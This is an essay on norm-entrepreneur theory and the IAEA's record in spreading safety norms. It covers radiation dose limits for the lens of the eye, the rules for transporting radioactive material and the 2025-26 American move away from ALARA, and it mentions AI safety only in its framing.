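# Norm entrepreneurs in international regimes: the IAEA's record and its lessons for AI safety

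## What a norm entrepreneur is, and what the IAEA can and cannot do

A norm entrepreneur is a person, state or organisation that promotes a new standard of behaviour and tries to get others to expect it of one another. Scholars of law and international relations use the term to explain how practices such as slavery, or the laying of anti-personnel mines, lost acceptance. Most of the famous examples are campaigners, but international organisations can also be norm entrepreneurs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the civilian use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. For most of its history it has also tried to turn good technical practice, on matters from radiation doses to guarding uranium, into conduct that governments expect of each other. Some of its recommendations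 became law almost everywhere, while others stalled and one campaign failed. Since 2023 governments, researchers and companies have run a comparable campaign for safety norms in artificial intelligence, and many of them have looked to the Agency as a precedent.

### How the idea developed

Most scholars define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "state", "reactor operator" or "doctor". A norm differs from a mere regularity because people attach a moral judgement to it. Those who follow it earn approval or at least no comment, while those who break it draw disapproval or have to offer an excuse. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the source of most of the current vocabulary, calls this quality "oughtness". The term does not imply that a norm is good. Slaveholders and many of their neighbours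 thought slavery was proper, and the institution could not have lasted without that belief.

Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they study what people say in response to it. In the 1990s, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this explanation as evidence of a norm against land mines, since American officials would have had no reason to give it if nobody thought the mines were wrong.

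In *Global prohibition regimes*, Ethan Nadelmann (1990) described norm entrepreneurs before they had that name. He asked why activities such as piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and aircraft hijacking had become crimes almost everywhere. Part of his answer was that states acting alone or in pairs cannot suppress a crime that crosses many borders. The rest concerned moral and emotional motives, including religious belief, humanitarian feeling, conscience, fear, prejudice and "the compulsion to proselytize". He called the people who acted on such feelings across borders "transnational moral entrepreneurs".

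Nadelmann found that most of these prohibitions developed in four or five stages. At first, most societies regard the activity as legitimate, and states often take part in it. Jurists, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs then redefine it as an evil, and later campaign for every state to criminalise it. If they succeed, police act against it in much of the world and international institutions coordinate their work. In some cases the activity eventually survives only on a small scale and in obscure places. He thought this last stage depended mainly on how vulnerable the activity was to policing, and new technology can make it more or less vulnerable. A prohibition with near-universal support may therefore still fail.

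The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein came to the subject through domestic issues such as smoking, littering and recycling. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, Sunstein (1996) argued that many people publicly comply with norms they privately dislike, because anyone who objects alone faces all the social disapproval. A norm that looks solid may therefore be fragile. Norm entrepreneurs, whom he defined as "people interested in changing social norms", can exploit the gap between what people think and what they show. Each person who openly defects makes it less risky for the next to do so, until a tipping point after which people who stay loyal to the old norm attract disapproval instead. Sunstein called the growing movement a norm bandwagon and the rapid shift a norm cascade. His examples included the attack on apartheid and the fall of Communism.

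His mechanism depends on people hiding their dissent. Governments mostly state their positions openly, and a government that opposes a new treaty usually does so because it has something to lose. When Finnemore and Sikkink applied the idea of a cascade to world politics, they therefore had to find other reasons why states follow one another.

### The life cycle of a norm

"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between the first two. Different actors drive each stage, for different reasons.

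In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, had what Finnemore and Sikkink call a transformative experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped to found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted its cause through the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders to abandon an older norm that treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Promoters of a new norm always face older ones, and they spend much of their effort redescribing the issue, which the literature calls framing. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained supporters after they changed the name and campaigned against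 the practice as violence against women. Some entrepreneurs deliberately offend, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences, refused to pay taxes and broke the windows of government buildings. An intergovernmental agency cannot use such tactics and has to win its arguments in committee.

Finnemore and Sikkink say that norm entrepreneurs take on these burdens out of empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea, but they accept that many act on a revised view of their own interests. Salaried officials who promote a safety standard probably belong in that group, since their training, careers and convictions all lead them to support it.

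Entrepreneurs who work across borders also need an organisational platform. Some build one for a single cause, as Dunant did. Often, though, they work from a standing organisation that has other purposes, and its structure and the professions of its staff influence which norms it promotes. Many economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. The platform also limits how entrepreneurs can promote a norm. An organisation with money to lend has leverage over weak states, but networks that deal with powerful states can rarely coerce them and have to persuade them instead. In most cases, entrepreneurs must also get the norm written into specific international rules before it can spread far, because written rules define what counts as a breach and how other states should respond.

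The tipping point comes when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that tipping rarely happens before about one-third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it matters which states these are. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain were critical to the ban on land mines because they made them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral stature can have a similar effect, as it did when South Africa under Nelson Mandela supported the ban. Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and no criteria for predicting it.

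Before the tipping point, a government usually needs pressure from a domestic movement to adopt a norm. During the cascade that follows, governments adopt it without that pressure, because states that have already adopted it praise, censure and sometimes pay them, and international organisations monitor what they do. Governments give in for three related reasons. The first is legitimacy: a government seen as a rogue loses trust abroad, and its citizens may think less of it when they compare it with foreign governments. The second is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs. The third is esteem, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. The evidence on conformity and esteem comes mostly from psychological experiments on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that it is hard to generalise from a person to a state.

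At the internalisation stage, people stop discussing the norm. Nobody in a foreign ministry now asks whether medical staff should have immunity in war. Professional training brings about much of this change, because it teaches people what to value as well as what to do, and officials carry those values into policy. Habit accounts for the rest, as people who often meet to work on shared technical tasks come to trust one another, and a change of procedure can bring governments closer together without anyone having planned it. For an agency of engineers, physicists and inspectors, this habit of working together may matter more than any public campaign.

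Norms spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and when promoters can tie them to a norm people already accept. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that two kinds of cause appeal especially strongly across cultures, namely legal equality of opportunity and the protection of innocent people from bodily harm where the chain from cause to injury is short. They used this to explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's votes succeeded when the temperance movement, with many of the same organisers, did not. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, was unconvinced by arguments of this kind, since chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal. Timing also matters, because wars and depressions discredit old ideas and lead governments to look for new ones. Reactor accidents have created similar openings for the IAEA.

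### Votes for women and the land-mine ban

Women's suffrage is the case with the best numbers. Finnemore and Sikkink date the start of the campaign to the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 in the United States; an international association followed in 1904. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage first, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain, so the great powers were not instructing the rest. By 1930 twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those then in existence, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, a few of them under no domestic pressure at all. The pace had risen roughly tenfold, from one state every four years to more than two a year. Some of the later adopters, including India, were new states that wrote equal suffrage into their first constitutions. They complicate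 the arithmetic but fit the theory rather well, because by the late 1940s the founders of a state considered votes for women a normal part of statehood.

The campaign against anti-personnel mines moved much faster. By May 1997 sixty states supported a ban, again about one-third of the total, and the Ottawa treaty followed that December. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that month, when in fact they signed it. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 122 states signed at Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, and 133 had signed by the time the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* adds the Holy See and two Pacific dependencies to the Ottawa total, and names Canada, Ireland and Mauritius as the first to ratify. The treaty was to enter into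 force six months after its fortieth ratification, which therefore came around September 1998.

The correction still leaves a cascade, but it changes which act spread from state to state. A state that signs a treaty announces an intention, and it accepts the obligation only when it ratifies. The sixty supporters of May 1997 had not even signed, whereas the twenty suffrage states of 1930 had changed their laws. In these two cases, the one-third threshold therefore rests on counts of different acts. Scholars noticed this rough regularity afterwards, in campaigns that had succeeded, and campaigners would be unwise to treat it as a target.

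The mine ban also raises a question about critical states. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) compares it with the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties, and both took off quickly. Petrova argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, whereas scholars had usually held that norms emerge either with great powers' backing or despite their opposition. On her account, the early adopters wanted to lead and campaigners praised them for leading. The shaming of laggards and the imitation of peers, on which most of the literature relies, mattered less at that stage. The absence of the great powers might help because it lets states such as Canada or Norway lead.

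It is unclear how far the finding extends. A treaty can spread among states that do not use a weapon without affecting the states that own most of it. By the definition of a critical state given above, the three large opponents were critical to ridding the world of mines, even if they were not critical to the signing of a treaty. In nuclear affairs, the states with the most reactors and weapons are very often the ones whose conduct is at issue, so an agency that provoked their opposition in the hope of a cascade would be taking a large risk.

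### Objections to the model

One objection to the three stages is that real norms do not develop in such an orderly way. Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True, who studied gender equality at the United Nations in a 2012 article, prefer to treat norms as processes whose content keeps changing as they spread. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that completion of the cycle is not inevitable and that many norms never reach a tipping point, but they tended to write as if a norm's content stays the same throughout. The stages are still useful labels for how far a norm has progressed, provided that one checks at each point what the norm has come to mean.

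Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) raises the same worry about Southeast Asia in the 1990s, where governments adopted foreign ideas about common security after local leaders had adapted them to the region's habits of informal consultation and non-interference. The governments rejected a proposal for more intrusive involvement in one another's domestic affairs because it could not be adapted to those habits. In Acharya's account, the supposed recipients of a norm help to create it. Antje Wiener goes further and holds that contestation, meaning dispute over what a norm means, when it applies or whether it is valid, is normal and a source of legitimacy, because people have little reason to respect a standard they may not question. Her argument has considerable merit, but two governments that disagree over whether a rule covers a particular reactor still accept the rule, so their dispute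 differs in kind from one in which a government rejects the rule outright.

Opponents of new norms organise too. Alan Bloomfield coined the word "antipreneur" for those who defend an existing norm against a new one. He pointed out that they start with an advantage, because the old arrangement is already in place and they need only block change. Finnemore and Sikkink left room for rival norms but said much less about rivals with a strategy. The gap matters for an agency whose governing body consists of states, since some of them will be the opponents. The remedy is to find out in each case who resisted and what they were protecting.

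Norms can also decay. Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland began to withdraw from the mine ban in 2025, and all five had left by March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*. All five border Russia and cited the Russian threat as their reason. A defender of the norm life cycle can reply that roughly 160 parties remain, and that governments which follow the exit procedure and explain themselves still accept that leaving needs a justification. Even so, the ban proved weakest among states that had come to expect a use for mines, and it had probably always been easiest to keep for states that did not.

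The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control* (2013) presents a broader account of change, from a book by Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. They trace the evolution of arms control norms to four sources: entrepreneurs, conflicts inside a regime, outside events and new technology. Their entrepreneurs include international organisations and states such as Iran and Egypt, which they class as "determined critics" of the existing order. Shocks had less effect than one might expect. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led governments to add particular measures to existing regimes without much altering their course. Disputes over justice, above all over the right of developing states to technology and assistance, ran through all the regimes they studied and are built into the IAEA.

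### What the IAEA may do, and to whom

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency in 1953. States adopted its charter, the IAEA (1956) Statute, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, writes that 81 countries approved it. By 2017 the Agency had 168 members.

Three organs run the Agency under the IAEA Statute. The General Conference is the yearly assembly of all members, with one vote each. It may discuss anything within the Agency's scope and make recommendations, and the budget and the appointment of a Director General require its approval. The Board of Governors, which has 35 members, makes most substantive decisions. The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, with provision for every region, and the Conference elects the other 22. The leading nuclear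 states therefore practically always have seats, but they have no veto, because the Board decides most questions by simple majority and the budget by two-thirds. The Director General heads the staff for a four-year term, under the Board's authority and control. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. This gives an energetic Director General some room to campaign, and Mohamed ElBaradei and Rafael Grossi both used it.

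In discussions of norms, "the IAEA" can mean the staff or Director General acting as norm entrepreneurs, or the platform that a group of member states uses to promote a norm.

Article II of the Statute directs the IAEA to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and also to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. Critics see a conflict of interest in both promoting and policing a technology. Hibbs answers that every country with nuclear power has to keep the two apart. He tells of an East African delegate who arrived at an Agency seminar in 2006 with plans for a reactor within ten years and left thinking it would take thirty, though one anecdote does not settle the matter. The Agency's budget shows more clearly how the two tasks are connected. Most members belong chiefly for technical cooperation,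 the Agency's programme of practical help with nuclear techniques. Members with and without advanced nuclear industries agreed to let the budget for that programme rise alongside the budget for inspections. Between 1970 and 1994, annual spending on inspections rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the cooperation fund from about $5 million to about $50 million. Some participants thought the bargain cynical, but it gave developing countries a reason to accept controls that mostly served other states' concerns.

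Article III.A.6 allows the Agency to "establish or adopt" safety standards to protect health and to minimise danger to life and property. The Agency is to apply them to its own operations, and to operations that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information that it has supplied or that are under its control or supervision. Elsewhere, the standards apply only if the parties to an arrangement between states request them, or if a state requests them for its own activities. A hospital that receives a radiation source through an Agency project must therefore meet the standards, but a power reactor that a country builds with its own money and suppliers need not, unless its government chooses to adopt them. Article III.D adds that the Agency must act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

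According to Hibbs, people in the 1950s assumed that Agency inspectors would one day check installations against the safety standards, much as they check nuclear material. The Agency gave up that aim in the 1970s because no treaty supported it. It had also tried since the 1960s to make the standards legally binding, but the Board never agreed. Some of the resistance was reasonable, because a minimum that binds everyone is hard to raise later, and an international regulator might blur the principle that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety.

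The Agency's powers are far stronger in safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the Agency and comply with it fully. The Agency must notify the UN Security Council if this work raises questions for the Council. In nuclear security, the protection of material against theft and sabotage, the Agency is an adviser with no legal right to inspect. Its Statute does not mention the subject, and its work there has depended on outside events and on members' willingness to support it.

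### Where its authority comes from

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) draw on Max Weber's study of bureaucracy to explain why governments might heed advice they are free to ignore. They find two sources of authority in international organisations. One is what Weber called rational-legal authority. Modern people think it right to obey impersonal rules that a competent office has made by a proper procedure, and the official who applies them can always cite the rules as justification. The other is expertise, meaning knowledge, training and experience that politicians don't have readily available and must get from the staff.

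Both work best when the organisation appears to stand outside politics. Its officials present themselves as neutral servants of others, and their power depends on other people accepting that description. UN peacekeepers, for example, work hard to avoid looking like the tool of any great power. The appearance of neutrality may be partly a myth, as Weber thought, since every bureaucracy serves some set of values, but the organisation has to maintain it. *The Involuntary Watchdog*, a chapter on the IAEA's legitimacy since the 1970s, describes the Agency doing this after the Cold War. When its verification powers grew and became a political issue, it responded by trying to depoliticise its development work and giving that work more emphasis.

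Barnett and Finnemore name three kinds of power that organisations exercise with such authority. Officials classify, as when staff of the UN refugee agency decide who counts as a refugee. They fix meanings, as the World Bank did with "development", over which it had far more influence than its share of aid money would suggest. And they spread norms, often with missionary zeal. People who write a safety standard use all three kinds of power when they sort practices into acceptable and unacceptable, give a word like "safe" a definition that a regulator can use, and send experts round the world to explain it.

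Hibbs sees the effect in the field where the Agency's legal powers are weak. The technical quality of its standards and the value of its expert missions give it an authority that the Statute does not. Governments whose companies sell reactors now routinely urge first-time buyers to invite an Agency review before the plant is finished. If a buyer's government declines, its citizens may conclude that it has something to hide. The review thus creates the pressure for legitimacy that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

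Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states, argue that an organisation gets its norms and authority from its strongest members. Barnett and Finnemore grant that strong states sometimes drive an organisation, but object that realists rule out any other possibility in advance and so never test for it. They cite studies of human rights, weapons taboos and the environment in which organisations promoted policies that strong states did not at first support. The IAEA's staff spent decades asking for binding safety standards that the Board would not give them, which they would not have done if they merely relayed the wishes of powerful members. The staff therefore have aims of their own, but the refusals also show that their authority seldom prevails against a determined Board.

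### Four questions for every case

Endorsing a norm, adopting it in law and changing conduct are separate events, but even careful scholars easily confuse two of them, as happened with the mine ban. To distinguish them, one can ask who endorsed the norm, who formally adopted it, whether conduct changed, and how violators justify themselves.

Endorsement covers votes, declarations and pledges. It takes little effort and matters most when it comes from a critical state. Formal adoption means ratifying a treaty, writing the norm into national law or regulation, or making it a condition of a contract. A norm can gain either one without the other. For example, the General Conference can recommend a text that hardly any parliament sees, and many countries can write a technical rule into national law without anyone giving a speech in its favour.

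Conduct is harder to establish. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm's strength separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because otherwise the argument is circular. Researchers also need to ask whether the behaviour would have changed anyway, for example because a new method was cheaper or a supplier demanded it.

What violators say is often the best evidence of whether a norm is accepted. A government that denies the facts, or pleads a special exception as the United States did over Korea, concedes that the norm exists. A government that calls the norm illegitimate is attacking it, and if others join in, the norm may be at risk regardless of the number of ratifications. Silence is harder to interpret because it can mean either that everyone takes the norm for granted or that nobody expects anyone to keep it, and we can tell which only from the record of conduct.

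## Radiation dose limits and transport rules: recommendations that became law

The IAEA's oldest way of spreading a norm needs no treaty and attracts little publicity. Its staff and outside experts write a technical text, and bodies with legal power then copy it into their own rules or cite it there. Lawyers call the second method incorporation by reference. Either way, courts can then enforce what had been a non-binding recommendation. Limits on radiation dose and the rules for transporting radioactive material both became law this way.

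### How the Agency writes a standard

The Agency published its first safety standard, on the safe handling of radioisotopes, in 1958. By March 2024 it had 134 in print and was revising about a fifth of them, according to *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Delattre, 2024), a presentation by the head of the section that manages them.

The standards form three tiers. At the top, the Safety Fundamentals state one objective, to protect people and the environment from harmful radiation, and ten principles. The two principles that matter most for radiation doses are limitation, which caps the risk to any individual, and optimisation, under which operators should reduce doses as far below the cap as is reasonable. The second tier, the Safety Requirements, sets out what an operator or government must do to meet the principles. The third tier, the Safety Guides, recommends ways of doing it. The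 British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), notes in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that requirements use the word "shall" and guides the word "should", and that a user may replace the measures in a guide with equivalent ones. This wording helps anyone drafting a law, because a "shall" sentence can be copied almost unchanged.

Until the mid-1990s each technical area had its own drafting procedure, and some publications were inconsistent with each other. Since 1995 one procedure has covered all of them. A staff member first writes a proposal explaining why the series needs a new or revised standard. Specialist committees, whose members come from national authorities, review it. The five committees cover nuclear installations, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies. The Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior regulators that oversees the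 series, must approve the proposal before drafting starts. Staff write the draft with experts from regulators and industry, the committees examine it, and every member state gets 120 days to comment.

The Agency expects each government to consult interested parties at home and send one combined reply. Staff must list every comment and record how they resolved it. A member state's comment takes precedence over a conflicting one from an observer organisation. The committees check the revised draft and the Commission endorses it. The Board of Governors must approve fundamentals and requirements, but the Director General can approve guides without the Board.

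The IAEA says the whole process takes several years. Its drafting manual, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), gives a minimum time for each of fourteen steps. For a set of requirements, these minimums add up to about two years and seven months if the text is a short addendum, and about three years and five months if drafting takes a year. Consultation, review and approval therefore take far longer than writing.

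The delay is useful because, by the time the Board votes, many of the officials who will later write the national rule have already read the text and had their objections answered. This is the habit of working together that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. The review process also limits a standard to what governments were prepared to accept. The manual even makes one editor responsible for rewording or deleting statements likely to harm the Agency politically or financially.

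### The limit for the lens of the eye

Radiation can cause cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Many of the workers at risk are doctors who stand beside patients and use X-ray images to guide operations. Specialists measure the energy that tissue absorbs in grays, then convert it to sieverts to account for how harmful each kind of radiation is. For X-rays, the two figures are the same.

Most dose limits begin with the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists whose recommendations no government has to follow. For many years it advised that the lens of the eye should receive no more than 150 millisieverts (mSv) a year. It believed that cataracts formed only above a threshold of 0.5 to 2 grays for a single exposure, or 5 to 6 grays for long-term exposure. *Radiation Dose to the Eye Lens through Radiological Imaging Procedures*, a study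 of trauma surgery, describes later research suggesting that this view underestimated the risk, including some studies that found suspected cataracts below 0.1 gray. In April 2011 the ICRP lowered the threshold to 0.5 gray and recommended a limit of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

The IAEA was then finishing a revision of its Basic Safety Standards, its general requirements for radiation protection. It included the new limit in an interim edition that same year and in the final edition of 2014. Inside the European Union, the limit became binding through Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which governments adopted in December 2013 and had to write into national law by February 2018. *Summary of the European Directive 2013/59/Euratom* gives the limit as 20 mSv in a single year, or 100 mSv in any five consecutive years with a maximum of 50 mSv in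 one year. Apprentices and students aged 16 to 18 have a lower limit of 15 mSv. Germany enacted the change through a radiation protection law and an ordinance that took effect at the end of 2018. German hospitals must now by law observe a limit that a private body of experts recommended.

It is hard to say how much of this was the Agency's doing, because the European directive followed the ICRP's advice directly and would probably have contained the same number anyway. Japan is better evidence of the Agency's influence. According to *The impact of the 2020 diagnostic reference level revision*, a study of Japanese hospitals, Japan began reviewing its rules after the recommendation had entered the Basic Safety Standards. The nuclear regulator's advisory council set up an expert committee in 2017 to assess the radiation dose to workers' eyes. A second committee, set up in 2018 to prepare the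 legal change, reported in September 2019. *A multicenter study of radiation doses to the eye lenses* dates the revised ordinance to April 2021, ten years after the recommendation was made. The ordinance allows up to 100 mSv over five years and up to 50 mSv in any one year.

The United States, which has more power reactors than any other country, did not adopt the lower limit for the lens of the eye. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quickly asked for public comment, publishing *Annual Dose Limit to the Lens of the Eye* in August 2011. In 2014 it sought views on a wider revision of its radiation rules and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters, most of them unfavourable. Many commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost. The NRC abandoned the revision in December 2016. *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology*, a joint guideline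 of the European and American professional societies, therefore lists two limits for doctors' eyes, an average of 20 mSv a year in Europe and 150 mSv a year in the United States.

The NRC defends the higher limit of 150 mSv a year in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a proposed rule that would leave it in place. It accepts that evidence of harm at lower doses is growing, but calls the findings preliminary. In 2016, an American advisory council chartered by Congress recommended a limit of 50 mSv. The NRC replies that 150 mSv is already less than half of the ICRP's new threshold. This argument is weak because the limit applies to a single year, while the threshold applies to a dose that can build up over many years. A worker who received 150 mSv every year would pass 500 mSv, the equivalent of 0.5 gray, during the fourth year, whereas reaching that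 dose at 20 mSv a year would take 25 years.

American law had diverged from the ICRP's recommendations long before. When the ICRP lowered its recommended whole-body limit from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20, the NRC declined to adopt the change in its 1991 revision, and its commissioners rejected a reduction again in 2012. The regulations are still based largely on the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, and one provision on reactor releases uses methods from the ICRP's first publication, issued in 1959. The same problem arises wherever a law copies a technical text, because the law keeps the old version until somebody amends it, even after the experts have revised the original.

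### Packages, aircraft and ships

Transport regulations went through more steps to reach national law, and had a stronger effect. In 1959 the UN Economic and Social Council asked the IAEA to draft recommendations on transporting radioactive substances, and the Agency issued its Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material in 1961. Despite their title, they bind only governments that have adopted them.

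The transport rules rely mainly on the package for safety, whatever vehicle carries it. A small quantity of a medical isotope can travel in a fairly simple container that withstands rough handling. Spent reactor fuel needs a package designed to survive a severe accident. Tests for such designs include a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface and thirty minutes in a fire at 800 degrees Celsius. The shipper must choose the right package and label it correctly. The people who load it must understand the label and keep packages properly separated from passengers and from each other, but they don't need to know much nuclear physics.

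Other bodies can easily borrow a rule built around packages. The UN's Model Regulations on the transport of dangerous goods sort hazardous cargo into nine classes, and the provisions for class 7, radioactive material, come from the IAEA's text. The Model Regulations are only recommendations, but two specialised UN agencies turn them into binding codes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes technical instructions that states must apply under an annex to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has a dangerous goods code for ships, which became mandatory in 2004 under the main treaty on safety at sea. European agreements on road and rail freight contain the same provisions.

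The Agency plans for this borrowing. Under its drafting manual, staff look for possible co-sponsors, including ICAO and the IMO, when they first propose a standard, and invite those that accept to the drafting meetings. An organisation that co-sponsors a set of requirements is expected to base its own on them. Co-sponsors can therefore object during drafting, and they have less reason to write a rival version. The Agency also updates the supporting guidance. *Safety standards under development*, its list of work in progress, includes a new edition of the guide that explains the transport regulations.

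A country with no nuclear regulator will normally still have an aviation authority and, if it has ships, a maritime one. These offices enforce the dangerous goods codes as a whole, so an airline that mishandled class 7 (radioactive) material would face the same penalties as one that mishandled petrol or acid, and could lose permission to carry any of them. International carriers also have to satisfy the authorities at their destinations. A foreign port may detain a ship with badly documented cargo, whatever the law in its home country. Training staff in one set of rules costs less than finding out which rules apply at each stop, and the airlines' trade association publishes a manual that cargo staff use every day. A clerk who rejects a wrongly labelled box has probably never heard of the IAEA. Finnemore and Sikkink's test of whether a norm is internalised is that people no longer discuss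 it, and by that test this norm is about as internalised as any the Agency has promoted.

Incorporating the transport rules into law settled how to carry radioactive material but gave carriers no incentive to accept it, and they can always comply by refusing the cargo. Some airlines, shipping lines and ports turn away consignments that meet every requirement because the volumes are small and the training and paperwork are burdensome. These refusals have delayed medical isotopes that lose their value within days. The Agency has been working with governments and carriers on the problem since the 2000s.

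### The American challenge of 2025 and 2026

The most serious dispute over radiation protection in many years concerns doses below the legal limits. Regulators use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. Studies of atomic bomb survivors and other groups support the model down to about 100 mSv. Below that level, natural variation in cancer rates hides any effect. About 20 per cent of Americans will die of a solid cancer, and on the usual estimate of roughly 5 per cent extra risk per sievert, a dose of 10 mSv would add 0.05 percentage points. Applying the model below 100 mSv is therefore a cautious judgement about harm that nobody can measure.

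If no dose is entirely safe, it makes sense to reduce even doses within the limits. The ICRP advised in 1959 that doses should be "as low as practicable". The phrase later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, and the ICRP and the IAEA now call the idea optimisation. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to drop both ALARA and the assumption that no dose is entirely safe, mainly on the ground that low doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because no authoritative scientific body supported that claim as a basis for regulation.

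On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on LNT and ALARA. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticised the existing approach as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The Department of Energy then removed ALARA from its regulations, which apply to its reactors and those in its pilot programme for new designs.

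The NRC's proposal of 1 July 2026 is more cautious about the science than the order was. It keeps the linear model because the agency found no alternative ready for regulatory use. In response to the order, the agency also considered fixed limits below which no further precautions would be needed, but concluded that the evidence did not support them for cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis which found that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, compared with the annual limit of 50 mSv for workers. The main dose limits would stay as they are. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA in the regulations, with stricter precautions as doses pass set levels on the way to the limit. Other provisions would let workers exceed an annual limit if they stayed within a cap over several years, and let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

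The public could comment until 31 August, according to *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The American Institute of Physics reported that officials expected to issue final rules in November 2026.

The NRC objects mostly to how people have applied the principle. It says that "reasonably" has lost its force and that plants now feel obliged to make any reduction they can, however small. Companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and most spend well above the NRC's benchmark. Inspectors may also enforce such a vague duty inconsistently. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that it was lowering safety standards. "We're just removing the ambiguity," he told reporters on a call (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). He expected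 little change at existing large reactors but thought that companies designing small ones could move faster.

Critics answer that the science has not changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that the NRC has reaffirmed the linear model while discarding the principle that follows from it. Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer at the University of Illinois who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, argued in January 2026 that looser rules without new research would not speed up nuclear power, and that the commissioners needed better data first (summarised in American Nuclear Society, *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*, 2026). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, adds that people living near nuclear sites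 could receive higher doses than they do now.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since a duty without a stopping point is hard to plan for. But the NRC could have defined a stopping point and kept the principle. It considered clarifying the principle but decided that this would not settle the matter permanently. It also estimates that the reform would save the businesses it regulates a total of about $9.5 million a year, though it says it could not quantify every benefit. That is a modest saving for a reform meant to help revive an industry.

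### The four questions applied

Governments endorsed both sets of rules with little ceremony, by commenting on drafts and voting in the Board. Almost all states have formally adopted the transport rules, because a state that wants international air and sea traffic has to accept the codes that contain them. The eye-lens limit has spread less evenly. It is law in the European Union and Japan, but the main American rule still uses the limit that the ICRP abandoned in 2011.

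Evidence about conduct is more limited. According to the Japanese study of doctors' eye doses, cardiologists and gastroenterologists who work without eye protection are likely to exceed the new limit. A hospital can therefore be subject to the law and still break it routinely if its staff do not wear lead glasses. By contrast, the NRC complains that most American nuclear companies pay more to reduce doses than its benchmark implies. If so, ALARA has become a professional habit as well as a legal duty. Fear of inspectors may explain part of the spending, and the proposed rule would help to show how much, because it would remove the duty but let plants keep their present programmes. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* confirms that none would have to change. If doses stayed low without the duty, that would show that radiation protection staff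 had internalised the norm.

The American justification points to a disagreement about what the norm means and how to apply it, rather than to the norm's decay. The NRC still accepts the international standard and is trying to show that it complies. It argues that the graded approach satisfies both the optimisation requirement in the IAEA's Basic Safety Standards and a treaty on reactor safety, and that it is returning to what ALARA originally meant. It would also incorporate more than a dozen ICRP publications into American law by reference, as optional methods for calculating doses.

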